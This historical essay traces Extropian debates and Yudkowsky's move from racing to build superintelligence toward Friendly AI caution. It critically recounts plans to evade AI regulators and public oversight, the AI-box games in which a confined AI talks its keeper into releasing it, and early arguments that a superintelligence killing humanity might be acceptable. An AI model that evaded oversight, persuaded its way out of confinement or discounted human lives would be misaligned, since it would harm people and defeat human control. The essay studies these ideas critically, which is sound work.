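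One defence of Drexler is that if what he predicted happens by the 2050s, he will have been wrong only by a factor of two. A historian might consider that a respectable error, but someone who was forty in 1995 and hoped to live to see it would be about a hundred instead of seventy. Early dates are not simply a sign of hope, though. Drexler's assemblers could also produce weapons in enormous quantities, so anyone who expected the cures within thirty years should have expected the weapons in the same period.

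The FAQ said far more about the benefits. The items that Munafo copied promised that nanotechnology would end ageing and disease and bring unprecedented wealth and perfect recycling. They mentioned war only as something that might delay nanotechnology, whereas Bostrom, who listed much the same benefits in 2005, also mentioned vast arsenals. The items also described a novel by Vinge in which humanity disappears at the height of its progress, and took him to imply that everyone had ascended to a higher form of existence. A reader less invested in the future might have wondered whether everyone had died. Munafo copied only the items that interested him, so the full FAQ may have been more balanced.

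### The argument about Vinge, September 1998

The Observer's reporter wrote in 1995 that Extropians "never look down", and gave Robin Hanson as his example. Three years later, Hanson led the sceptics in the list's best-known debate about the singularity. A selection of fifteen posts from that debate survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), in which Hanson tried to establish what Vinge was claiming and whether there was any reason to believe it.

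On 7 September Hanson discussed the idea that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors that do the thinking. He pointed out that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the past century, he added, processors had become much faster without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too few to matter. He thought that if their total power became thousands and then billions of times greater than humanity's, problem-solving ability might rise by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if computers dominated the economy and kept improving at their usual rate, output would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

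In Hanson's cautious scenario, the world economy would still double every two years, growing about 41 per cent a year. By Bostrom's figure, it has doubled about every fifteen years in modern times, which is a little under 5 per cent a year. But people could watch Hanson's scenario happen and respond, whereas they might have no time to respond to an explosion that took days. Someone who agreed with Hanson therefore had a reason to worry less about AI, regardless of how much he hoped for from it.

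Vinge joined the discussion on 16 September through Hanson, who forwarded his messages. He reduced his claim to two points. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than any earlier progress. He then ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. His first was a "very hard takeoff" arising from networks of many small processors. His second was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but was unwilling to defend them.

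Vinge, the man most closely associated with the singularity, had told the list that its most abrupt form was also the most likely, and nobody in the selected posts then asked how people would survive it. Damien Sullivan had argued on 13 September that the singularity had already happened, because companies and markets could build things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person understood. On the 16th Michael Lorrey assured members who fell behind that there would always be "niches and reservations" for them, as he said there were for "savages" now. The novelist Damien Broderick replied with a joke about geeks. Vinge wrote again on the 19th and did raise a kind of danger, that people who succeeded in becoming superhuman might change too much to remain the same people.

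Finney came closest to the question of survival. On 7 September he reposted a message about the common analogy that humans are to posthumans as insects are to humans. He wrote that insects can't understand us but predict us well enough for their own purposes, since butterflies avoid us and lice and cockroaches thrive off us. He suggested that we might likewise draw some simple conclusions about posthumans. Finney was writing about whether we could understand posthumans, and his analogy is less comforting about whether we could live with them. A butterfly's instinct to avoid large animals doesn't help it when a farmer sprays the field. The insects that thrive around us are also a biased sample, because we no longer see the ones that did badly.

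In the last post of the selection, on 20 September, Mitchell Porter joked that he had settled everything with a coin. He said a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not raise them to its own level, but that it remained uncertain "whether it would leave them entirely alone". This was the most direct mention of the danger in all fifteen posts.

List members had already thought about AI risk. When Tabarrok went through the archive, he was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk they had covered in 1996. The September 1998 discussion is limited evidence of their views, because Hanson had deliberately narrowed it to Vinge's claims about speed, and fifteen posts are a tiny sample of some 130,000. Still, two weeks of discussion among some of the best-informed people anywhere could pass without the arguments from 1996 having much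 effect.

### A critic who liked them

Goertzel admired the Extropians' courage and found their writings far more interesting than most of what he read. But in September 2000 he argued that people should oppose "with great vigor" their central idea of combining transhuman technology with an uncompassionate libertarianism.

Goertzel's main evidence was a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of his robots. Moravec replied that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what mattered in the long run was what remained. Goertzel conceded that Moravec was playing devil's advocate. But if Moravec meant it, he had gone further than in *Mind Children*, where he at least called the machines a threat. A person who regards human extinction as no great loss sets L close to zero in the expected-value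 formula, so even a very high probability of extinction gives him no reason to stop.

Max More had promised something kinder, a superior being who would "exude benevolence". Goertzel thought the contradiction between the two men was both the movement's core weakness and a source of its energy. He also noticed that Extropians wrote little about how the benefits would reach everyone else, which made him doubt that they took the question seriously. In the mid-1990s he had suggested on the list that compassion might be a universal ethical value. Members responded with some abuse and some refutations in the style of Ayn Rand, then returned to their earlier discussion.

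Goertzel also theorised that Extropianism relieved its followers of the confusion of ordinary life by giving them certainty. If so, they would have had a motive for ignoring bad news. But he based the theory mainly on one close friend, Sasha Chislenko, and warned against generalising from him.

Goertzel, a critic of the Extropian movement, feared a catastrophe caused by humans. He imagined future despots, half machine, who sold air by the cubic metre and cited Extropian writings to justify killing people who were going to become obsolete anyway. He described Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would rewrite its own code to become smarter, but raised no concern that such a machine might turn on its makers, the danger that would later divide the movement. He was also confident that the Extropians would remain on the fringe and that their ideas had very little chance of dominating the future.

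### The Transhumanist Declaration

When Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism, without the "cultishness" that some critics saw in the earlier groups. Bostrom describes the Transhumanist Declaration, one of the association's two founding documents, as a concise consensus statement of basic principles. It gives danger a place that none of More's five principles had given it. The signatories declared that it would be tragic if the benefits of technology failed to arrive because of technophobia and needless prohibitions, and also if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies.

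More had warned Extropians against recklessness, but as advice on how to pursue progress well. The Declaration said that the technology itself could cause extinction, and treated this and the loss of the technology's benefits as comparable tragedies. It did not name AI as a likely cause of extinction. It counted the welfare of artificial minds along with that of humans and animals, a very different view from the one in Moravec's rocket comparison.

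The change also fits a distinction in Taillandier's (2021) *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, which finds three liberal ideas of who makes history in transhumanist writing: the individual free to remake himself, the market that organizes knowledge, and the rational summing of everyone's long-term interests. Extropians relied on individuals and markets. Anyone who sums long-term interests can hardly avoid the subject of extinction, but it is awkward for the other two ideas, because no one can opt out of extinction and no market would survive to price it.

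The two groups remained close on policy. The association's members believed that people were more likely to benefit from new technology by embracing it than by trying to ban it, and More himself contributed to the FAQ that accompanied the Declaration. Their call for systematic research into the long-term consequences of these technologies was new. For its first few years, however, the association was a loose group of volunteers who mostly talked online and drafted documents.

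## 1996 to 2000: the argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Extropians mostly argued about whether and when the singularity would come. Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, told them to bring it about. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, which he posted to the list on 18 November, he announced two web pages that he thought would interest every human on Earth. The first argued that humans could not comprehend beings smarter than themselves and that discussing life after the singularity was futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

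Two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) explained why this meaning was only interim. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. For example, someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. Yudkowsky thought these chains ended in goals that came from evolution or upbringing and that nobody had justified. He thought a goal that justified itself would be the true meaning of life, and would be the same for every mind because it would not depend on anyone's desires. He had not found such a goal, but a far more intelligent mind might, so in the meantime people should build such a mind.

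In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a moderate probability to the superintelligence finding that every goal was worthless. He ignored this possibility when deciding what to do, since if nothing matters then no choice is better than another. That step is sound, but the argument leaves out the possibility that things matter because people care about them, in which case people already have a good deal to lose. The argument also supports reaching the singularity more than it supports reaching it quickly, because a meaning of life discovered in 2050 would be as good as one discovered in 2010. The case for hurrying was based on nanotechnology instead.

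### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set out how to build a self-improving AI and why it was urgent. The surviving copy dates from April 2001. However, Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, had already given the Extropians its target date of 2010 on 1 January 2000, along with a table of contents that included "If nanotech comes first". With one premise supplied by his *Singularitarian Principles* of the same day, the argument runs as follows:

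1. Military nanotechnology is the likeliest cause of human extinction, and at current rates it will arrive in about 2010.
2. Nobody can prevent this with a ban.
3. Only a mind more intelligent than ours could end the danger for good.
4. AI is the quickest route to such a mind, and the easiest to speed up.
5. Therefore people should build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrives, by 2010 and preferably by 2005.

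Yudkowsky compared the technologies by "CRNS time" (Current Rate No Singularity), the date each would arrive if nobody intervened and no other advanced technology sped it up. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's 1995 forecast of 2015, allowed for recent breakthroughs and investment, and estimated even odds of arrival by 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020, ten years after that date, and mind uploading in 2040. Researchers starting in 2000 would therefore have to do twenty years' work on AI in ten years to finish by 2010, or in five to finish by 2005.

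The 2010 deadline passed without a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky already knew in 2000 that his picture of the war was incomplete. He found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and he could find no account of what nanotechnology would be capable of at each stage. He expected powerful organisations to develop its military uses at top speed and then to blackmail or attack their rivals. He also thought nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits of nuclear weapons, which had helped to prevent nuclear war. These are good reasons to worry about nanotechnology, but weaker reasons for a deadline of 2010, because the deadline also depends on timing.

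Under the plan, volunteers would first develop an open-source AI that helped programmers find bugs. Companies would adopt it to save money, and the resulting industry would improve it until it was close to redesigning itself. Singularitarians would then run the final version, the "Last Program", on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to get started.

Max More doubted that such a project would end as dramatically as Yudkowsky expected. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity and that More was one of the 13 who did. More was sure that human-level AI would come, but not that it would quickly become superintelligent. This was a serious objection to the plan, because an AI stuck at the human level could hardly stop a war. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with human abilities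 would also keep a machine's speed, like a Garry Kasparov who could pause for a fraction of a second while a computer checked a million chess moves for him. Each gain in intelligence would help the AI use its hardware more efficiently, which would make it more intelligent again. He conceded that More could be right, because humans are all at roughly the same level and that level might be a natural ceiling. In that case he thought the AI would be stuck for at most ten years, but that was the whole length of the race.

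### Staying out of reach of regulators

If only AI can save humanity from extinction, anyone who slows it down endangers everyone. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky told singularitarians to be ready to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade the rules if opposition failed. He advised them to keep copies of their work in several offshore locations and to be prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. They might also have to go underground, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He thought a complete ban in the United States was unlikely, but hoped that obvious readiness to leave might discourage legislators from passing one.

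He would have preferred politicians not to notice the project. In the easiest path he described, there would be no television fad about the singularity, and supercomputer vendors would either believe in the project or turn "a blind eye when the time comes to run the Last Program". He didn't expect to be so lucky. He had already decided against running the program across the internet, largely because that would have been a tempting target for regulation and protest.

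He also did not want anyone to vote on what the AI should value. He regarded the deepest questions about the singularity as engineering questions, and wanted to protect the engineers from governments, a global vote and even his own institute's board. (He otherwise favored openness, and wanted the institute to publish everyone's salary.) Fear of extinction gave him a reason to hurry and to keep away the people most likely to slow him down, some of whom might have asked what would happen if the AI turned out badly.

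Yudkowsky did consider how hope could mislead people. He advised writers to present the hopeful side of the singularity first, because readers who already cared about "Apotheosis", his word for endless growth for everyone, would more easily accept that the risks were necessary. He thought this was legitimate if the risks were worth taking. But he called it unethical to use readers' attachment to Apotheosis to persuade them that there were no risks, since that would exploit "what they want to believe". His warning to fellow believers was the probability version of the complacency charge.

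In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a separate mailing list for people who wanted the singularity "as fast as possible". He excluded discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of ethics. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but anything longer belonged on the Extropians' list. He called such questions entirely legitimate, and he had a practical motive for excluding them, because Extropians had complained that their list produced too much talk and too little action. Still, the rules prevented the people most likely to build the AI from arguing at length on the new list about whether it would be good.

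### Why a superintelligence was supposed to be good

The argument for speed also depends on the premise that a superintelligence would use its power well. If it would not, building one quickly might only replace one cause of extinction with another.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky defined the goal as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Under these definitions, an AI that killed every human and carried on by itself would meet the goal and would not count as a failure. He added that most singularitarians wanted to share the singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

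His method for choosing between plans leaves the same gap. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity. Another lowers these chances to 20 and 45 per cent. The planner multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the results. If every other outcome counts as zero, the first action is better only if the singularity is more than twice as good as the war is bad. But the example gives "Singularity" a single value, and a singularity that killed everyone would need a separate one.

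Yudkowsky accepted that some kinds of superintelligence might be nicer than others, but he argued that quarrels over which kind to build would delay them all and make war more likely. He didn't think people could "afford to be picky, at all". This advice is sensible if the choice is between a nice superintelligence and a slightly nicer one, but terrible if some of them would kill us.

Yudkowsky had given his reasons for trusting superintelligences, or "Powers", in December 1996. He argued that a mind that questioned all its goals would look for the one that justified itself and might drop the goals its makers had built in, and he concluded that "the Powers will be ethical". He therefore opposed constraints like Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought might backfire badly. He thought that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it and spare us. If our lives had no such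 meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms.

The argument's weak point is a premise he mentioned only in passing, that the true goal must be able to override the built-in ones. People still want to eat after they learn why evolution made them hungry. A machine could likewise understand that nothing justified its goals and still pursue them. To give them up, it would need to already want to drop unjustified goals, and someone would have to design it to want that. In 1996 the premise let Yudkowsky treat the machine's motives, which Good had worried about, as a problem that intelligence would solve by itself, but he abandoned the premise in the next few years.

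By September 1998, while Hanson's debate about Vinge was under way on the list, Yudkowsky, then 18, was less sure that ethical machines would be good for people. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky 1998), he still expected the Powers to be ethical but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms", perhaps just for efficiency. He also admitted that his earlier belief that he would survive and become a Power had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", a kind of wishful thinking about AI that he would later criticize.

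Yudkowsky's remedy was to make his conclusion independent of the odds. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity would hardly change as the probabilities of the various outcomes moved between 0 and 90 per cent, which allowed him to weigh the arguments calmly. Because his plans didn't depend on the odds, he had less reason to distort his estimate of them, but also little reason to try to improve them. Building superintelligence at a 90 per cent chance of disaster has positive expected value only if the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from disaster. Yudkowsky reached that sort of ratio by treating the loss as small. He argued that humanity would certainly die out within a billion years anyway, and that it might not be so horrible to die "giving birth to something greater".

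The "Apotheosis" passage of *The Singularitarian Principles* goes further, suggesting that if superintelligences did break us up for spare atoms, they might be right to do it. Yudkowsky wrote that if we were intelligent enough to understand the issues, "we would agree and commit suicide". Some of this passage may date from the April 2001 revision, although both of his earlier posts also mention spare atoms.

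This defence assumes that a superintelligence would destroy us because it had discovered something true about ethics. It might instead do so in pursuit of an arbitrary goal its makers had given it by mistake, and then there would be no insight for us to agree with. Yudkowsky's reasoning in these texts covers machines that know better than we do and care about being right, but barely covers machines that are simply very good at achieving their goals.

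### A toy calculation

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the argument depends on this premise. Suppose nanotechnology has a 3 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year until somebody builds a superintelligence that ends the danger. Humanity's chance of surviving a ten-year delay is then 0.97 to the power of ten, or 74 per cent. If AI is harmless, launching it now makes survival certain and is therefore much safer than waiting.

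Now suppose that an AI launched today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 10 per cent. Launching now gives a 50 per cent chance of survival. Waiting gives about 66 per cent, because humanity has a 74 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology for those ten years and then a 90 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Waiting is now better, even though the danger from nanotechnology is the same as before.

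At these odds, an extra year of work is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good AI by about a thirtieth of its current level, for example from 50 per cent to a little over 51.5. Yudkowsky's other reason for speed, the 150,000 people who die every day, doesn't change the answer here. At that rate, about 550 million people would die in ten years, or 9 per cent of the six billion then alive. Even after counting those deaths, waiting ten years would leave an expected 60 per cent of the six billion alive, compared with 50 per cent for launching now.

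Hurrying is again the better choice, however, if the yearly danger from nanotechnology is above about 5.7 per cent. Yudkowsky thought that war would follow nanotechnology quickly and almost inevitably, so he could have accepted a large risk from AI and still wanted to hurry. To make that case, he would have needed to estimate the risk from AI and compare it with the risk from nanotechnology. The benefit of waiting also depends on somebody spending the ten years on safety.

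### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete. He now thought a self-improving AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed. The institute therefore dropped its plan for an open-source industry in favour of a private research team, which made the project easier to start but harder for outsiders to inspect.

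Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to study the coming singularity and find ways to cope with machine intelligence, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence" (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*).

On its tax returns, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations file returns after the year they cover, so the institute may have adopted the word "Friendly" after its founding. The idea had certainly become important by April 2001, when the institute gained tax-exempt status. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky still gave the long-term purpose as directly implementing the singularity, but added that the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects. In 1996 he had argued that any sufficiently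 intelligent machine would become ethical on its own, which would have made such advice unnecessary.

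## 2000 to 2004: how the Singularity Institute came to fear what it had set out to build

In April 2000, three months before the founding of the Singularity Institute, *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Timeline of AI safety*). Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was not a transhumanist. He feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, and he proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

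Yudkowsky already agreed with Joy about the danger of nanotechnology but disagreed about the remedy. He had argued that January that bans would only make matters worse, and More later wrote much the same. This is an objection to Joy's proposal, though it doesn't address his warning. If bans fail, somebody may build a dangerous machine, but that doesn't make the machine safe or mean that you should build it yourself. Kurzweil was still presenting a very positive view of superhuman AI in a 2005 book.

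Yudkowsky's upbringing had inclined him to dismiss such warnings. In *Raised in Technophilia*, a memoir post from September 2008, he recalls his father saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which Jerry Pournelle argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. By the time he took up AI, he assumed that anyone who mentioned the risks of technology wanted either easy applause or an excuse to regulate it out of existence.

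In 2008 he still thought that evidence supported this attitude. According to figures he cited, slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000, so caution does four to twenty-four times as much harm as good. But people can make this comparison only because humanity survives bad drugs, counts the victims and corrects the mistake. Experience with technologies that humanity survived is a poor guide to one that might kill everyone.

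### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

The clearest early evidence that Yudkowsky's views were changing comes from an argument on the Extropians' list in September 2000. Zero Powers, a member, supposed that a superintelligence would resent spending its time on people's puny problems. Yudkowsky replied on the 5th that an evolved human would feel that way, but that nobody could use human intuitions about goals to predict what a superintelligence would do. When Michael Lorrey suggested that a human-made machine would also be a product of evolution, Yudkowsky answered that it need not share the behaviour that evolution had given its makers.

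Two days later Jon Reeves asked why a machine would go to the trouble of exterminating several billion people. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to, but worried that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would use us "for spare parts". An AI would have the goal of being friendly to humans only because its programmers had put it there.

So Yudkowsky had the main argument of his later writing two years before the realisation that he dates to late 2002. But he still held the old premise. On the 6th, he considered what would happen when an AI began to ask whether its goals were justified. If an objective morality existed, the AI would find it, and the programmers' goals would "get junked anyway". If none existed, the AI would have no better goals to replace them with and, as he had written the day before, should do what people asked "for lack of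 anything better to do".

He was calm about both cases, but neither is safe. In the first, the machine acts on whatever it has found, and he had conceded in 1998 that an ethical superintelligence might take people apart. The second depends on the assumption that a machine with no purpose of its own will obey by default. But a machine with no goals does nothing, and obedience is itself a goal that somebody has to specify correctly, including whose orders count and what it means to carry them out.

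At the end of the month, Yudkowsky advised a member named Emlyn not to worry about loopholes in an AI's instructions, because an AI whose makers had succeeded would not want to exploit them. That is true, but the advice assumes the makers will succeed.

### Friendly AI as insurance

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls that he first adopted Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes it as something to do "just to be sure", because a design that would certainly be friendly is better than one that only might be. The messages of September 2000 confirm this account, since in them the programmers' goals last only if no objective morality exists to replace them.

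Yudkowsky made Friendly AI a research subject in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical text that the institute released on 15 June 2001. It set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need and analysed how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. His model was "volition-based Friendliness", roughly the idea that an AI is friendly if it helps people to get what they want. A June 2002 message to SL4, a mailing list about the singularity, described this model as still current and as the best model of morality that "Yudkowsky-2001" had been able to come up with.

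Despite the precaution, he still meant, by his own account, to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. After accepting that AI might be dangerous, he repeated the standard arguments against "relinquishment", Joy's word, though the memoir doesn't name Joy. In *Creating Friendly AI* he expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be unworkable. He no longer relied on a machine's intelligence to make it good, but he trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, whom he thought the most likely to handle the problem.

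Bill Hibbard, whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in October 2002, attacked this reliance. In *SIAI critique* he accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process. When someone defended the institute's guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard answered that values can only be derived from values, a direct objection to the idea that a mind could start with no goals and reason its way to good ones.

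Yudkowsky says his new concern changed his strategy in one way, by leading him to drop his plan for an open-source AI project. But in September 2000 he had said he dropped it because he had lowered his estimate of the resources needed. If that example is set aside, Friendly AI seems to have changed his research a good deal but hardly reduced his haste.

He was nonetheless working on the danger before late 2002. On 8 March of that year he played an AI confined to sealed hardware and persuaded Nathan Russell, who played its keeper, to let him out. In July he persuaded David McFadzean to do the same. Two games with a human playing the AI can't show much about real machines, but they are some evidence against Drexler's plan to confine AI.

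Yudkowsky blames the gap between his research and his plans on how gradually he changed his mind. He could admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, then 20, and each time repair the argument for the same plan. Changing an estimate in small steps is reasonable when the evidence arrives that way, but he was wrong to leave the plan unchanged as his estimate rose.

### A science fiction story

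By Yudkowsky's account, the break came while he was writing fiction. In 2002 he had drafted a chapter on how natural selection produced human intelligence. He thought of natural selection as blind and human intelligence as its opposite, able to look ahead. After reading the draft, Emil Gilliam suggested that Yudkowsky's view of AI was very close to his view of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien mind would probably be too difficult for people to design.

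Then, for a story, he invented a physical effect that had neither evolved nor learned to think, but forced events towards a particular outcome. With three examples instead of two, he saw that each was an "optimization process", something that limits the future to a small range of the possible outcomes. He found this more useful than talk of goals, because people who hear that a machine has goals imagine someone who wants things and might reconsider them or realise they were a mistake.

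A simple optimiser has a model of the world, which gives the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o if the machine takes action a, and a utility function U(o), which gives each outcome a score. The machine takes the action with the highest expected score, the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes. Greater intelligence means a more accurate model and a better search through the available actions, but it doesn't change U. A machine that learned everything about ethics could predict very precisely what people would call wrong, but it would still choose actions by the same scores.

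Suppose that U counts paperclips. One action makes ten of them and harms nobody, and another makes a thousand and kills everyone nearby. A machine that isn't intelligent enough to find the second action takes the first. A more intelligent machine that finds both will take the second, because it produces more paperclips. Its extra intelligence makes it dangerous, although it is no more malicious than the first machine.

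The argument also explains why the example of human beings had misled him. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls people telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, and invited anyone who disagreed to try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma, a puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. He may well have been right about people. Most of them start with some concern for others, and intelligence helps them work out what that concern requires. But intelligence would not make a mind good if it had no such concern to begin with.

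### The small target

If intelligence doesn't supply good goals, programmers have to, and Yudkowsky thought that people could live with only a tiny fraction of the possible goals. An example with invented numbers shows why getting the goals right might be hard. Suppose an acceptable future depends on a hundred separate features, and a single mistake ruins everything. If the programmers have a 99 per cent chance of getting each feature right, their chance of success is about 37 per cent. If they have a 95 per cent chance with each feature, it falls to about 0.6 per cent.

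A critic could dispute all of those assumptions. The argument also depends on the claim that AI designers did not know how to aim, because a small target isn't necessarily unlikely to be hit. Very few of the possible arrangements of steel would make a safe bridge, but engineers regularly build safe bridges because they know what they are aiming at.

Yudkowsky's best evidence for this was his own work. He now thought that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent, would have converted everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This makes sense if the machine's task was to look for a goal that justified itself and there is no such goal, because the machine would keep gathering the means to look for one. One bad design by a teenager doesn't prove that every designer would fail, but he had been sure of his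 design.

When Yudkowsky explained how small the target was to other people who hoped to build AGI, they asked how he could be so sure that they wouldn't win the lottery. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he answers that people who don't know the rules can't estimate the penalty for their ignorance. He concluded that he should not have gone ahead until he knew the ground was safe. That standard is too strict for most decisions, because hardly anything is known to be safe. It is easier to defend when a single mistake would kill everyone and waiting is possible, but even then the harm from waiting has to be considered.

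### What was left of the plan

The argument removed the premise that a superintelligence would use its power well. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs the reasoning that had protected this premise from the objection that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. By that reasoning, either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or nothing was right or wrong, so building the machine wasn't wrong either.

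This reasoning omits the case in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky says he had unknowingly assumed that any logic that could compel every possible mind to act must be what people mean by "right". But an optimiser need not act on anything outside its utility function.

His early posts show that he had seen the possibility of extermination but had an argument that it could not be a bad thing. He is therefore slightly unfair to his younger self when he says elsewhere in the memoir that he had thought progress towards superintelligence good "without a hint of danger".

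Without the premise, the race against nanotechnology was no longer a sufficient reason to hurry, and competition between AI projects was a weaker reason too. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the 2008 memoir that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Suppose that any hurried project, yours or a rival's, has a 5 per cent chance of producing a friendly AI. If you hurry, humanity's chance is 5 per cent, whoever wins. If taking your time cuts your chance of winning to 10 per cent but raises your chance of success if you do win to 60 per cent, humanity's chance is 10.5 per cent. Hurrying helps only if your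 rushed AI would be much safer than everyone else's.

Yudkowsky told the SL4 list much the same in December 2004. He wrote that being the best project counted for nothing, because a project also had to be adequate, "which is much harder". He also admitted that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, and called Friendly AI a harder problem than AI itself. Earlier that year, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had warned that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind, and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

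Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the order of events, or even the year, so these texts help date the change. The SL4 message of June 2002 still endorses the old model of friendliness, and the later texts show that the new view was in place by May 2004. His own date of late 2002 falls between the two.

### Two reasons for not stopping

Yudkowsky writes that he had failed to update for six years. His messages show that he changed his beliefs several times in that period, but he failed to change the plan. The memoir gives two main explanations for this.

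One is hope, which he describes in *Raised in Technophilia* as the lens through which he read Pournelle. It led him to place reason and hope on one side and ignorance and despair on the other. In 1997 or 1998 he heard fellow technophiles claim that people could easily defend themselves against nanotechnology with unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and while arguing he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected.

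He then decided that people must develop AI at full speed, before nanotechnology arrived. He had already been planning to do this for a different reason. His 1996 posts support this account, because in them he cited the meaning of life as the reason for haste. Recognizing his own wishful thinking therefore made almost no difference to what he did next.

He still believed that the future was "indestructible". He knew that he himself could die, and always wore a seat belt, but he thought that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the singularity would certainly follow and would be too intelligent to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he did not emotionally believe that it could fail.

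The other explanation is status. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky says that the public and other AGI researchers respected people who had code, or who at least claimed to be ready to write some. Anyone who admitted that he was not ready lost that respect, and there wasn't even a recognised name for someone who intended to build an AGI and was still working out how. Yudkowsky had absorbed this attitude himself. He considers whether he was also reluctant to delay the singularity, and thinks he didn't stop "mostly" because he was embarrassed at not being ready to code. A few lines later, though, he writes that "above all" he didn't stop because he had not understood, on a gut level, that "Nature was allowed to kill me".

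The explanations correspond to different kinds of complacency. Someone who feels that the future can't be lost will underestimate the probability of disaster. Someone afraid of losing face may estimate it correctly but still be unable to say "stop". In September 2000 Yudkowsky was explaining to others how an indifferent machine could kill them, while his institute prepared to build one. This fits the status explanation fairly well, but it also fits his claim that he could describe the danger without feeling it, and mailing list posts aren't enough to tell which is right.

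Fears about status and funding can also affect people who have no transhumanist hopes. Yudkowsky observes that AGI researchers easily imagine a headline about a rival who built it first, and founders easily imagine running out of venture capital, but the prospect of killing six billion people doesn't seem real to them.

In the December 2004 message he had also traced his mistake to arguments with his parents and others, which suggests that stubbornness was partly to blame. They had told him so often that intelligence had nothing to do with morality that he became practised at defending the link between them, and he then applied it to machines.

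### What he still wanted

Yudkowsky gave up his haste to build AI but kept his hope for it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, six years after the realisation, he writes that death and old age are the first things he thinks of when he considers the bad hands people are dealt. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he responds to the complaint that a Friendly AI would be a god ruling over everybody by saying that his scenario fits that description only if the present fact that humans age and die counts as a malevolent god. He also warns in that post that Friendly AI needs an extraordinary effort and that testing alone can't guarantee its values. There is little sign that he lost any hope before he became cautious, which suggests that hope by itself had not caused his complacency.

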